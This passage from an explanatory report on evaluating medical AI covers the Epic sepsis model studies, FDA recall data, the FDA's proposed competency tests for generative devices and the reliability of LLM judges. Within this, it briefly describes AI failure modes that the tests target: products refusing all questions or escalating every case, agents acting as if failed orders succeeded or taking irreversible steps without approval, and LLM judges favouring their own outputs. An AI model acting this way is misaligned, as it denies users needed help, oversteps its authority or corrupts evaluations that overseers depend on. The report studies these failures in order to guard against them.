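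A program that measured the curvature of an artery to a hundredth of a millimetre would do well on technical performance but fail on clinical association if nobody had linked curvature to stroke. American reviewers ask similar questions, but the European structure makes it harder to present an accurate measurement as a useful one. The maker can often supply the third part from stored scans and records, without following new patients.

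### The Epic sepsis model

In sepsis, the body's uncontrolled response to an infection damages its organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, the largest supplier of electronic patient records to American hospitals, released a model that scored each inpatient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals used the model, which had no FDA authorisation, so the case is better evidence about the measuring method than about the FDA. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites.

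*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the model against the records of 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63. At the cut-off studied, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays and missed 67% of the sepsis cases (1,709). About 12% of the alerts were correct, and many of those gave clinicians no new information. Only 183 alerts, or one in 38, identified patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics.

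According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic objected that the researchers had ignored the tuning that hospitals must do before they switch the model on. If tuning means choosing a better cut-off, skipping it cannot explain the low AUROC, which is calculated across all cut-offs. A difference in reference answers explains more. Epic had used billing codes to identify patients with sepsis, while the Michigan team used a clinical definition. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong on its own terms, but called a definition based on billing codes imprecise and of little clinical meaning.

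The model's score also depended on when its predictions were made. The model used information such as antibiotic orders, which doctors write once they already suspect an infection. A later Michigan study of 77,000 adults, described in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024), scored the same model in three ways. The model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time when the study counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. This fell to 62% when the study counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, close to chance, when it counted only those made before a doctor ordered a blood culture. A tester who used the first figure would have concluded that the model gave early warning, when much of its success came from doctors' suspicions.

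Results from other hospitals were no better overall. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies covering 11 sites and more than 900,000 hospital stays. The average AUROC was 0.65, and individual sites ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. Epic told TechTarget, in *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, that the review mostly covered its first-generation models, which is true of the sepsis results.

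Epic released a second version in 2022, which uses a different type of model and can be retrained by hospitals on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on the same 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems. The new version had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. It also did much better than the old one when the researchers counted only predictions made before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, with an AUROC still between 0.80 and 0.90.

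This is an improvement, but a hospital still has plenty to check. The researchers set the cut-off at each site so that the model would catch 60% of the sepsis cases. The cut-off was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital that used another's cut-off could miss most of its cases or get far too many alerts. Between 13% and 26% of the alerts were correct. Following Epic's advice, the researchers also excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because the model's scores are unreliable for them. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Sixty per cent of the remaining 70% is 42% of all cases, which is closer to what a doctor there would mean by the share of sepsis that the model catches.

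Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version on 198,494 encounters at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts without showing clinicians the scores. They compared the scores with three standard definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.94 under one definition (2,366 cases), 0.85 under another (3,881 cases) and 0.89 under the definition used to train the model (5,832 cases). None of the three is the single correct definition, so a maker free to choose among them could raise the reported AUROC by as much as 0.09 without changing the model.

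The mix of patients had an even larger effect. More than two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits after which the patient went home, and few of those patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, for whom the question is harder and matters more, the 0.89 fell to 0.75.

The choice of what to count can matter just as much. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the second version of the model has an AUROC of 0.86 when each patient counts once and 0.62 when each prediction counts separately, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. The patient-level figure suits a hospital that wants a daily watchlist, while the prediction-level figure is closer to the experience of a nurse who receives alerts throughout a shift.

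Some sepsis tools have kept their accuracy better from one data set to the next. *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction* reports that the Sepsis ImmunoScore had an AUROC of 0.85 on the patients used to build it, 0.80 on a separate group from the same sites and 0.81 on patients from other sites. The fixed-task method can therefore produce stable results when the maker tests on outside patients before launch. Hospitals had relied on Epic's first model for years before it was tested this way. By Epic's count in August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using that version, while 95, with 731 hospitals between them, had moved to the second. None of these studies measured whether either version saves lives.

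### Recalls and missing studies

Another way to judge the method is to look at what happens to devices after the FDA accepts their evidence. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 authorised AI devices to the FDA's recall database. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had 182 recalls between them, and the manufacturers attributed 109 of those recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors. A recall often means a correction or software fix, and the device may stay in use.

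After adjustment for company type, medical specialty and period of clearance, devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, with an interval from 1.6 to 4.7. Forty-three percent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for 510(k) devices in general. Part of that difference may arise because many AI devices are too new to have had a late recall. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

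A newer study supports the link only weakly. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Fraser and colleagues (2026) followed 903 devices up to August 2024 and counted 43 with a recall, typically a little over a year after authorisation. Devices with missing information about clinical studies had a recall rate 1.39 times that of devices with published studies. The interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with either no link or a strong one. Ren and colleagues nevertheless conclude that missing information goes with a higher chance of recall. Together, the two studies make the link plausible, but they cannot show that more testing would have prevented the recalls. Lee and Kramer's team found that recalls were even more strongly associated with the manufacturer being publicly traded, which they suggest may reflect pressure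 from investors to launch quickly. It could equally reflect sales, since a more widely used device has more users to discover its faults.

Both studies also depend on what makers and the FDA publish, and a public summary may leave out a study that the maker did. These omissions are common. In *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (2021), Eric Wu, Kevin Wu and colleagues read the summaries of 130 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 2015 and 2020. For 126 of them, the makers reported only retrospective studies, which use data collected before the study began. Ninety-three summaries did not mention testing at more than one site, and 59 did not give the number of patients.

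Later summaries give little more detail about the patients. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024) examined 692 devices authorised up to 2023. Fewer than 4% of the summaries gave the race or ethnicity of the people in the tests, and about one in five gave their ages. A care home manager who wants to know whether a fracture detector works on 85-year-olds would usually find no answer in the summary, even if the FDA's reviewers had seen one.

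The FDA's 2025 draft includes a sample public summary with a "model card", a short standard description of a model, the data behind it and its measured performance. A properly completed card would close many of these gaps, but the FDA only recommends using one.

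## Testing generative systems as clinicians are tested

The fixed-task method does not suit a chatbot that accepts any message and can give many acceptable replies. In its discussion paper of 18 August 2026 (docket FDA-2026-N-7874), the FDA raises the idea of a different premarket test for such products and asks the public 26 questions. The test would check whether a product has the skills its job requires, much as medical boards examine doctors. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and the FDA states that the paper does not set out the evidence makers must supply.

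The FDA calls this approach competency assessment. It starts with benchmarking, which involves no patients. In the next stage, clinical confirmation, the maker checks the product in real or realistic clinical use.

### Skills instead of inputs

Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) compares the FDA's problem with that of a medical school, which cannot test a student on every situation she will meet. The school tests her knowledge, reasoning and manner with patients, and infers that she will cope with cases the examiners did not think of. The FDA would make the same inference about software.

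When a maker tests a bleed detector on a representative sample of scans, a score of 90% estimates how often the detector will be right in use. A competency test can deliberately include far more emergencies than would occur in use, perhaps hundreds of heart attacks and strokes, to check whether the product recognises them at all. A score of 97% on such a test reflects performance on hard cases that examiners chose, so it doesn't mean that 97% of real users will get good advice.

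The FDA would test the finished product, set up as customers will use it, and not the foundation model alone. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, a maker adds instructions, a system for looking up documents, guardrails, a place in the clinic's workflow and a user interface to the model. Any of these can change the result. Suppose two companies build symptom checkers on the same foundation model. One instructs the model to ask every user about age and current medicines, and the other to keep replies under 50 words. The second product may leave out a warning that the first includes, so a buyer would learn little about either product from the model's score on a medical exam.

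There is also a legal reason. The FDA noted after a 2024 meeting of its outside advisers that foundation models may not be medical devices and may change quickly. The agency may therefore have no power over the model underneath a symptom checker that it regulates.

Testing only finished products means that 50 makers using the same foundation model will each have to test for its weaknesses. The FDA asks whether model developers could reduce this work by voluntarily filing confidential information about a model, which makers could then cite in their applications. Covington points out that each maker would still have to evaluate its own device.

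### The ten elements

The FDA divides benchmarking into ten elements, which Innolitics lists in full. They fall into four groups: safety, clinical proficiency, generalisability and agentic conduct. The last group applies only to agentic devices, which plan and carry out several steps themselves, often by operating other software. A maker would choose the elements that suit the product's intended purpose and risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). This table lists the FDA's elements with example tests added as illustrations.

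| Group | Element | Example of a test | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies | Over several messages, a user's mild headache becomes the worst of her life | Sending her to hospital late or never, or sending people with ordinary headaches |
| Safety | Staying within scope | A user begs an insulin app for advice on a relative's antidepressants | Giving the advice, or refusing ordinary questions about insulin |
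| Safety | Admitting uncertainty | A doctor asks about a treatment on which current guidelines disagree | Giving one answer with false confidence |
| Clinical proficiency | Clinical knowledge | A patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks for a painkiller | Suggesting ibuprofen, which raises the risk of bleeding |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering information | A patient says only "tired all the time" | Settling on a cause before asking about sleep, weight and medicines |
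| Clinical proficiency | Handling numbers | A parent asks for the dose for a child of 44 pounds | Reading pounds as kilograms, which more than doubles the dose |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | A patient who reads poorly asks what a test result means | Jargon, coldness or pressure to agree |
| Generalisability | Robustness | A tester runs one case 20 times, rewording it and reordering the symptoms | Advice that changes when the facts have not |
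| Generalisability | Performance across groups | People with different dialects, accents and levels of literacy describe the same symptoms | Worse advice for one group |
| Agentic conduct | Planning and using tools | An agent orders a blood test and the ordering system returns an error | Carrying on as if the order had gone through, or taking an irreversible step without a person's approval |

Several of the elements penalise excessive caution as well as recklessness. A product that told every user to call an ambulance would get full marks on a test containing only emergencies, as would one that refused everything on a test of scope containing only forbidden questions. Counting needless escalation and needless refusal as failures prevents products from passing in these ways. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce agrees with the FDA on this point, and wants any assessment of risk to weigh the harm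 of sending people to care needlessly as well as the harm of failing to send them.

Some failures appear only in long conversations, so a set of single questions and answers would miss them. The FDA wants tests of how quickly a product escalates as a patient's account gets worse, and of whether it resists a patient who wants to hear that nothing is wrong. To test scope, the FDA wants testers to apply emotional pressure and to steer conversations step by step towards a forbidden subject.

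Benchmarking suits some elements better than others. A tester can check a dose calculation against a formula. Communication is harder to benchmark because the FDA includes automation bias under it, meaning people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A grader can see from a transcript that a reply is overconfident, but can only guess whether a tired nurse would have believed it, so measuring automation bias requires testing the system with nurses.

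Averaging the ten results could hide a dangerous weakness, because a product that scored 99% on nine elements and 60% on recognising emergencies would average 95%.

### A ten-turn test of emergency recognition

This worked example uses the symptom checker from earlier to show how much a maker has to decide before such a test is meaningful. None of the numbers come from the FDA.

Clinicians first write 300 pairs of imaginary patients. Both patients in a pair open with the same message, such as "chest feels tight, prob ate too fast". In that pair, one man is having a heart attack, and his fact sheet records that his left arm aches and he is sweating. The other has heartburn, which has followed meals for years and eases with antacids. A second program plays each patient and answers questions from the fact sheet. If the symptom checker has not drawn out the decisive facts by the fourth message,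 the patient volunteers them. After that he pushes for reassurance, for example by asking whether he can leave it until morning. The conversation ends after ten messages and ten replies.

The program passes an emergency conversation if it tells the user to call an ambulance within two replies of the decisive facts appearing, and keeps to that advice until the end. Weaker advice, such as "consider seeing a doctor", fails. The program passes a heartburn conversation if it gives useful advice and never sends the user to emergency care. Refusing to discuss the symptoms fails either kind of conversation. A program that told every user to call an ambulance from its first reply would pass all 300 emergency conversations but fail all 300 of the matched heartburn conversations.

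As a pass mark, the maker might require the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the program's success rate to be at least 95% for emergencies and 85% for other conversations. With 300 conversations of each kind, the program could then fail at most 7 emergencies and 32 of the others.

The maker still has to decide how to score repeated runs, because that choice can determine whether the same program meets the same pass mark. Suppose the program handles any given emergency correctly 98% of the time. If the tester runs each conversation once, the program should fail about 6 of the 300 emergencies and will probably pass. If the tester runs each conversation five times and requires all five to be right, the program should succeed on only about 90% of the emergencies (0.98<sup>5</sup>), failing about 29 and missing the pass mark by a wide margin.

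The maker could add a rule that the program fails the whole test if it ever tells someone with an emergency that they don't need care. Even then, a program that makes this mistake in one emergency out of 200 would have a 22% chance of getting through 300 conversations without making it.

The limit on needless escalation depends on who uses the product. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 users have an emergency. A program that escalated the other 980 at the highest rate the test allows would needlessly send about 105 people to emergency departments or put them in ambulances. The real number would probably be lower, since the test's heartburn patients were written to resemble emergencies and most users' symptoms will not. A maker needs to consider the mix of users to tell whether 85% is strict or lax.

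### Setting and marking the exam

The FDA's principles for benchmark design cover the choices in this example. A maker would fix its methods and acceptance criteria before the test. Otherwise, a company that saw its system fail nine emergencies could decide that advice three replies late was soon enough. The maker would also base the marking scheme on clinical guidelines or have experts validate it. The graders would have to be independent of both the maker and the developer of the foundation model.

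Independent grading takes a lot of clinicians' time. Five runs of 600 conversations produce 3,000 transcripts, and two clinicians who each spend three minutes on every transcript will need 300 hours in total. Partly for this reason, the FDA leaves room for an LLM judge (a language model that grades another system's outputs) if it meets the same expectations of independence. On a plain reading, a maker could not build its product on one company's model and have another model from that company grade it. Innolitics, which sells this kind of testing work and has urged the FDA since 2024 to accept such judges, says the maker should also check the judge against a sample graded by people.

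The FDA uses "benchmark" mainly for published, reusable tests, though Wilson Sonsini expects the agency to consider tests that makers write for their own devices. A shared test would let reviewers compare products directly, an advantage that Innolitics singles out. But the FDA warns that a model's training data may include a public benchmark's questions, and that the cases may not resemble a particular device's patients. Public benchmarks may also become saturated, with nearly every product scoring so close to the maximum that the test no longer distinguishes good products from bad ones. A maker's own test can fit the device much better, but the maker has an interest in its device scoring well.

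One solution is for an independent body to keep a set of cases secret and test products on them. The FDA asks whether qualified third parties could do this, or could carry out parts of the assessment themselves. It cites two of its programmes as possible models. In one, it accredits laboratories that test devices against recognised standards, and in the other, it approves measuring tools that any maker can use. Neither currently covers generative AI. Secret cases lose their value as they leak, so the body would need a steady supply of new ones and funding to produce them.

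Simulated patients, like those in the worked example, would make new cases less work to produce. The FDA asks how makers should allow for the differences between synthetic and real data. If the program in the worked example wrote its patients' lines in clear, complete sentences, the test would be easier than the real work.

### The licensure proposals

The comparison with doctors comes from medical journals. According to Innolitics, the FDA cites three works: Patel and Blumenthal in *JAMA Health Forum* (2026); Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel, who set out a licensing framework in *JAMA* (2026); and Freyer and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* (2025). Eglovitch quotes the FDA's summary of two recent studies, both of which conclude that generative AI is too broad, changeable and opaque for current device rules to evaluate well. Both propose replacing those rules with a system modelled on a medical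 career, with training, licensing exams, supervised practice, periodic re-evaluation and public reporting.

The FDA has adopted the exam, supervised practice and re-evaluation from the way clinicians are tested, but it has not proposed a licence. An American state board licenses a doctor to practise medicine in general, so the doctor may legally treat both a sprained knee and a depressed teenager, whereas the FDA authorises a product for its intended use. A symptom checker that passed every element could tell adults where to seek care, but its maker would need further evidence before offering it as a treatment for depression.

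The narrower version also avoids, or at least postpones, a conflict with the medical profession. The American Medical Association, the largest association of American doctors, has adopted a policy that AI cannot be licensed as a physician, as its *Who can be licensed as a physician?* explains. This policy conflicts with proposals to license software as a practitioner, but not with a test that a device must pass before sale.

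### What the comments dispute

The FDA received more than 500 comments. *GenAI*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, describes the advice in them as competing. The main groups disagree about what a test should be accepted as proving and who should run it.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers, model developers and health systems, objects to the word "competency", arguing that passing a test could imply human-like or general ability. It wants makers to show how a product performs on specific tasks under its intended conditions of use, where it is unreliable, and what they have done about it. It also wants the FDA to develop the tests with industry and standards bodies.

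The Chamber's list of tasks includes gathering information from a patient, forming an assessment, finding suitable treatments, recognising when to escalate and responding to new facts. Most of these are already among the ten elements, so the disagreement is mainly about what a maker may claim after testing, and less about which tests to run. A buyer can examine the claim that a system "recognised 293 of 300 scripted emergencies", whereas "competent in emergency recognition" could lead the buyer to assume that the skill extends to emergencies nobody tested. The Chamber's wording is safer, though it also suits companies that don't want to be held to a general standard.

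The AMA, which represents doctors, has called for oversight in proportion to risk, which would protect patients and still support innovation. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of their devices, because the companies are best placed to evaluate them. This argument is persuasive for premarket testing, since a maker can run 3,000 conversations before launch, while a family doctor who buys the product sees a few outputs at a time and has patients waiting. But it is hard to reconcile with the demand for independent graders, because the maker also has the most to gain from a pass.

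Device makers have generally preferred the powers the FDA already has. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI*, reports that after the 2024 advisory meeting AdvaMed, their main American lobby group, called those powers sufficient for generative products. The American College of Radiology replied that the FDA needed to update its routes to market. Healthcare Dive reports that device companies took AdvaMed's position again when the FDA asked separately about monitoring AI devices in use. But Innolitics, which helps other companies through the regulatory process, welcomes most of the competency approach.

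Patient groups worry more about products that arrive too early. In a comment on an earlier FDA consultation, the National Health Council, which represents patient organisations, warned that weak validation and vague rules for how people and AI should work together can create new dangers. It accepted that faster access can help patients, but only with strong monitoring after launch. The comment predates the ten elements, so it shows only the council's general attitude.

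### Objections to the approach

Critics of exams can point to ChatGPT, an early version of which reached a passing score on the US medical licensing exam in 2023. Three years later, Digital Health Insights observes, clinicians are in no danger of losing their jobs, despite headlines predicting that they would soon be obsolete. Exams work for people partly because someone who can do a hard task can usually do related easier ones. A candidate who can diagnose a rare enzyme disorder can almost certainly convert pounds to kilograms, so an examiner needn't check. A language model might make the diagnosis but sometimes get the conversion wrong. The medical work cited earlier suggests that this is a practical concern, because exam-style scores did not predict performance on real records.

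The design of the FDA's exam partly answers this objection. Its ten elements cover much more than knowledge, and the robustness element tests for a weakness that medical boards can largely ignore, since few doctors change their answer when a question lists the symptoms in a different order. The agency also accepts that benchmarking may not establish how a device performs in real use, so it adds clinical confirmation. The exam is therefore a reasonable filter, because a product that fails to recognise scripted heart attacks should not be used with patients. A pass is not yet proof of competence, which would require evidence that products with higher scores do better with real patients.

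Lenz raises a more practical objection. Device makers normally derive their pass marks from design inputs, the written requirements a product must meet. The FDA has not explained how to write such requirements for a product whose outputs vary and which may keep changing, and Lenz thinks this question should come before any discussion of how to test. The worked example has the same gap, since its 95% and 85% figures were not derived from any such requirements.

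The FDA suggests that a maker could set the pass mark by comparing its device with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians, or with a median clinician in practice. Suppose the maker gave the same 300 emergencies to family doctors and the median doctor handled 92% of them correctly. A 95% requirement would then hold the software to a higher standard than the people it assists. If emergency specialists handled 99%, the same requirement would look lax. The regulator would therefore have to choose between generalists and specialists, which the FDA recognises but has not done. The median is also a modest standard, because about half of all clinicians do better.

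The last dispute is over the FDA's powers. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work, and fear confusion between regulators. One likely source is that states, not the FDA, license doctors. The agency has deliberately left the question of its authority open, and Arnold & Porter notes that the discussion paper does not address whether the FDA could adopt these ideas under existing law.

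The doubt seems manageable for premarket testing. Lenz notes that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are close to verification and validation, which device makers already carry out to show that a product meets its specification and its users' needs. On this view, the FDA can ask for a ten-turn emergency test under the same powers it uses to ask for a reader study. Lenz expects it to need new powers mainly for controls after sale. Covington likewise sees no sign that the FDA intends a separate standard of evidence for generative devices. The legal risk would grow if the FDA began to present a pass as permission to practise, which is another reason to prefer the Chamber's narrower wording.

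Formal rules may take years. Covington notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that the main guidance came later. In the meantime, the agency made policy through individual decisions. In 2020 it accepted the first predetermined change control plans, in which a maker agrees future changes with the regulator in advance, several years before Congress authorised them. Competency assessment could develop in the same way, with the tests used to authorise the first generative device becoming the model for later ones. Crowell & Moring already advises makers to build the capacity to run such tests, with methods, pass marks and independent graders settled in advance.

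## Checking the graders and the test data

The symptom checker's 3,000 test transcripts have no answer key, so someone has to decide whether "best get that looked at today" counts as telling a man with a heart attack to call an ambulance. Two clinicians may grade the reply differently, and a language model's grade may match neither of theirs. The symptom checker's score therefore reflects grading errors as well as its own mistakes.

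### Rubrics

Developers often grade free text with a rubric, a list of criteria, each worth a set number of points, that a grader marks as met or not met. For the heart attack conversation, a rubric might give 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance and 4 for asking about other symptoms, and take away 8 for suggesting an antacid. A reply that recommended both an ambulance and an antacid, but did not ask about other symptoms, would score 2 out of 14.

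HealthBench, a medical benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 grading criteria. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that the conversations came from machine generation and from people trying to make models fail. The original benchmark uses a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, as its grader. A successor, HealthBench Professional, has 525 cases built on clinicians' own queries. It adjusts scores for reply length because length can influence automated graders, as *InclusionMed* (2026) explains.

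### How closely graders agree

The simplest check on a grader is to have someone else mark the same replies and count how often the two agree. This count can be misleading, because if 90 of 100 replies are good, a grader that passes every reply without reading it will agree with a careful clinician 90% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. Two graders who each pass 90% of replies at random would agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. HealthBench studies mostly use another measure, macro F1. *LiveMedBench* (2026) explains that macro F1 scores a grader separately on "met" and "not met" verdicts and averages the two scores, so the more common verdict cannot dominate. If 90% of replies are good, a grader that passes every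 reply would score 0.95 on "met", 0 on "not met" and 0.47 overall.

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies. In the 13 studies it compared on raw agreement between LLM judges and experts, the median was 83% and the range was 66% to 96%. One study with 80% raw agreement had a kappa of only 0.59. In another, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time, and a company could truthfully advertise the higher figure.

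Physicians also disagree with each other. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians, each on whether a reply met a single criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, and in 25.8% of those about emergency referrals. Differences in how strict the physicians were explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, but no higher when the medicine was uncertain. Test writers can therefore prevent some disagreement by supplying missing facts, though most of it has no known cause.

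GPT-4.1 has a macro F1 of 0.709 when measured against these physicians, which is about as good as the physicians' agreement with one another. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports 0.698 for a newer judge, Gemma-4-31B, and 0.672 for the physicians themselves. In a Japanese adaptation, *JHealthBench-L* (2026), two physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 criteria, with a kappa of 0.51.

A good judge can therefore match a physician about as well as a second physician would. This may be enough to compare two chatbots, but it is weak evidence about safety, because a judge could reach the same figure by agreeing with physicians on thousands of routine criteria while missing the few replies that could kill someone.

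### Bias and blind spots

Language models used as judges tend to favour their own work. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, first measured this on coding tasks, where a computer can check the answer. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failed code as failed code from unrelated models. On HealthBench, the bias moved models' scores by up to 10 points, and criteria about communication and emergency referrals were among the most susceptible. That figure measures departure from a vote of five language models, not from physicians' judgments. On a separate instruction-following test, having several judges vote reduced the bias but did not remove it. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) found a judge with the opposite bias, which marked its own answers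 down.

Evidence on whether LLM judges are too lenient is mixed. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, removed part of the user's last message and asked graders whether the reply showed appropriate uncertainty. Four LLM judges said yes for 66% to 84% of 50 replies, while two independent clinicians said yes for 52% and 70%. The judges were clearly more lenient than the stricter clinician, but not clearly more lenient than the other. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a panel of LLM judges was on average almost a full point stricter than clinicians on safety.

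High agreement on one question can also hide failure on another. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) tested whether chatbots give in to simulated emergency patients who demand unsuitable care. The combined vote of three LLM judges matched two physicians almost perfectly on whether the chatbot gave in (kappa 0.94 to 0.96). But the physicians thought the chatbot had avoided the issue in 5% and 11% of the 95 conversations, and the judges never chose that label. For reasons like this, *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends checking a judge against physicians separately for each criterion.

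### Philips plants errors

The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) describes a more direct way to test a judge. In the 2024 to 2025 pilot, Philips worked with Auto Impression, an early product that drafts the short summary, or "impression", in a radiology report. Philips wanted to know whether a language model could grade these drafts and whether synthetic reports could supplement real ones in testing.

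Philips started with MIMIC-IV, a public database of anonymised American hospital records. A language model wrote 4,000 synthetic reports that copied the structure of real ones but contained different findings. Another model wrote impressions, and a judge scored each impression from 0 to 10 for accuracy, completeness, clarity and groundedness (whether the report's findings support it).

To test whether the judge detected errors, Philips planted five types of clinically relevant error in 20 real and 20 synthetic reports, giving 100 altered samples in each set. The errors included swapping left for right, naming the wrong organ and turning a positive finding into a negative one. Philips also used a separate set of altered reports, some with only small changes to the text, to test whether noise would distort the judge's scores. It ran each judging prompt ten times to measure how much the scores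 varied. Planting errors is a strong design because the tester knows where each one is. But the published results do not include how many of the planted errors the judge caught or how much its scores varied.

The results do compare the judge with two radiologists on 70 pairs of reports and impressions. When shown the judge's scores, the radiologists agreed with them 84% of the time for clarity, 78% for groundedness, 75% for accuracy and 65% for completeness. This is an easy test to pass, since people may accept a score they would not have given. When the radiologists gave their own scores out of 10, one had only "fair" agreement with the judge and the other "fair" to "good". The radiologists' agreement with each other was also only fair.

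The judge gave high scores, often a 9, and had trouble with badly written human text. It treated missing information as a failure of groundedness, while the radiologists counted it under completeness. It also gave higher scores to impressions that included recommendations, even inappropriate ones. The radiologists objected, for example, to recommendations for surgery, which are normally beyond a radiologist's role. A maker that tuned its product to score well with this judge could add more unwanted recommendations to its reports.

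In another exercise, two radiologists rated 20 real reports and their synthetic counterparts for quality and similarity. Their ratings showed no significant agreement. The only significant correlation was between their ratings of how professional the real reports' language was, and it was negative (−0.52), so reports that one radiologist rated higher tended to get lower ratings from the other. The MHRA suggests that the sample was too small or that the radiologists needed more training in the scoring, but in either case ratings this inconsistent are a poor standard for checking a machine.

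### Synthetic cases

Synthetic cases can fill gaps in a test set. A hospital may see a rare tumour twice a year, while a language model can write 50 reports of it in minutes and vary the patient's age, sex and other illnesses. Philips found several diagnosis codes in its synthetic reports that were absent from the real ones. Most of these reports scored between 0.6 and 0.8 for similarity in meaning to their originals, where 1 is most similar.

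These measures show that the new reports differ from the old ones, but not that the differences are medically plausible. One radiologist could not tell synthetic reports from real ones, but this is stronger evidence of realistic style than of medical accuracy. The risk of implausible cases is greatest for the groups that synthetic data is meant to help. For example, frail people with sepsis may have no fever. If the model that writes the cases was trained on few such patients, it may give them all a fever, and a product could pass every case but still miss sepsis in real patients without one.

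The MHRA also warns of circularity, in which one model repeats another's errors instead of checking them. If the models that write, answer and grade a case all treat the same wrong dose as correct, the product gets full marks. The Philips work had a related weakness. According to the MHRA, the test reports were based on MIMIC-IV, which was also in the training data of the language model, Claude Sonnet 3.5.

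Automatic changes to real cases can go wrong too. Afrasyab checked 33 of his shortened prompts and found that 24 broke off mid-word, 14 could still be answered safely and 7 did not involve a clinical decision. A low score on such prompts may result from flaws in the test. British device regulations do not specify whether or how manufacturers can use synthetic data as evidence, and the MHRA's pilot recommended guidance on its quality and use.

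### Counting invented content

AutoMedica, another company in the pilot, makes SmartGuideline, which answers clinicians' questions about treatment. The program looks up passages in British clinical guidelines and drug references, and a language model then writes an answer from them (a method called retrieval-augmented generation). AutoMedica compared SmartGuideline with ChatGPT-4o. People checked every answer for hallucinations, which counted as major if they could affect diagnosis or treatment.

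| Version tested | System | Answers | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | SmartGuideline | 413 | 0 | 35 (8.5%) |
| Early | ChatGPT-4o | 80 | 6 (7.5%) | 0 |
| Later | SmartGuideline | 436 | 0 | 5 (1.1%) |
| Later | ChatGPT-4o | 436 | 23 (5.3%) | 3 (0.7%) |

The early figures are uncertain because the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* gives 333 SmartGuideline tests, not 413, which would raise the omission rate to 10.5%. Since 333 plus 80 is 413, one document may have used the combined total by mistake.

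The later result is good evidence that looking up sources reduces hallucinations, though zero in 436 is still compatible with a true rate of about 7 in 1,000. The size of the advantage depends on how hallucination is defined. Twelve of ChatGPT's 23 hallucinations involved correct information that the source material did not support, and only seven involved factual errors. Counting only factual errors would give ChatGPT a rate of 1.6%.

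AutoMedica counted a response as an omission if the program gave no answer or wrongly said that it lacked the information. SmartGuideline could list the signs that a patient with a leg ulcer needs referral, but gave no answer when asked for the "referral criteria". AutoMedica considered such failures low-risk because they gave the doctor nothing to act on. Experts at the MHRA's workshop countered that missing information can do as much harm as invented information, especially if the clinician doesn't know it is missing. Under AutoMedica's definition, an otherwise full answer that left out a dangerous drug interaction would not count as an omission.

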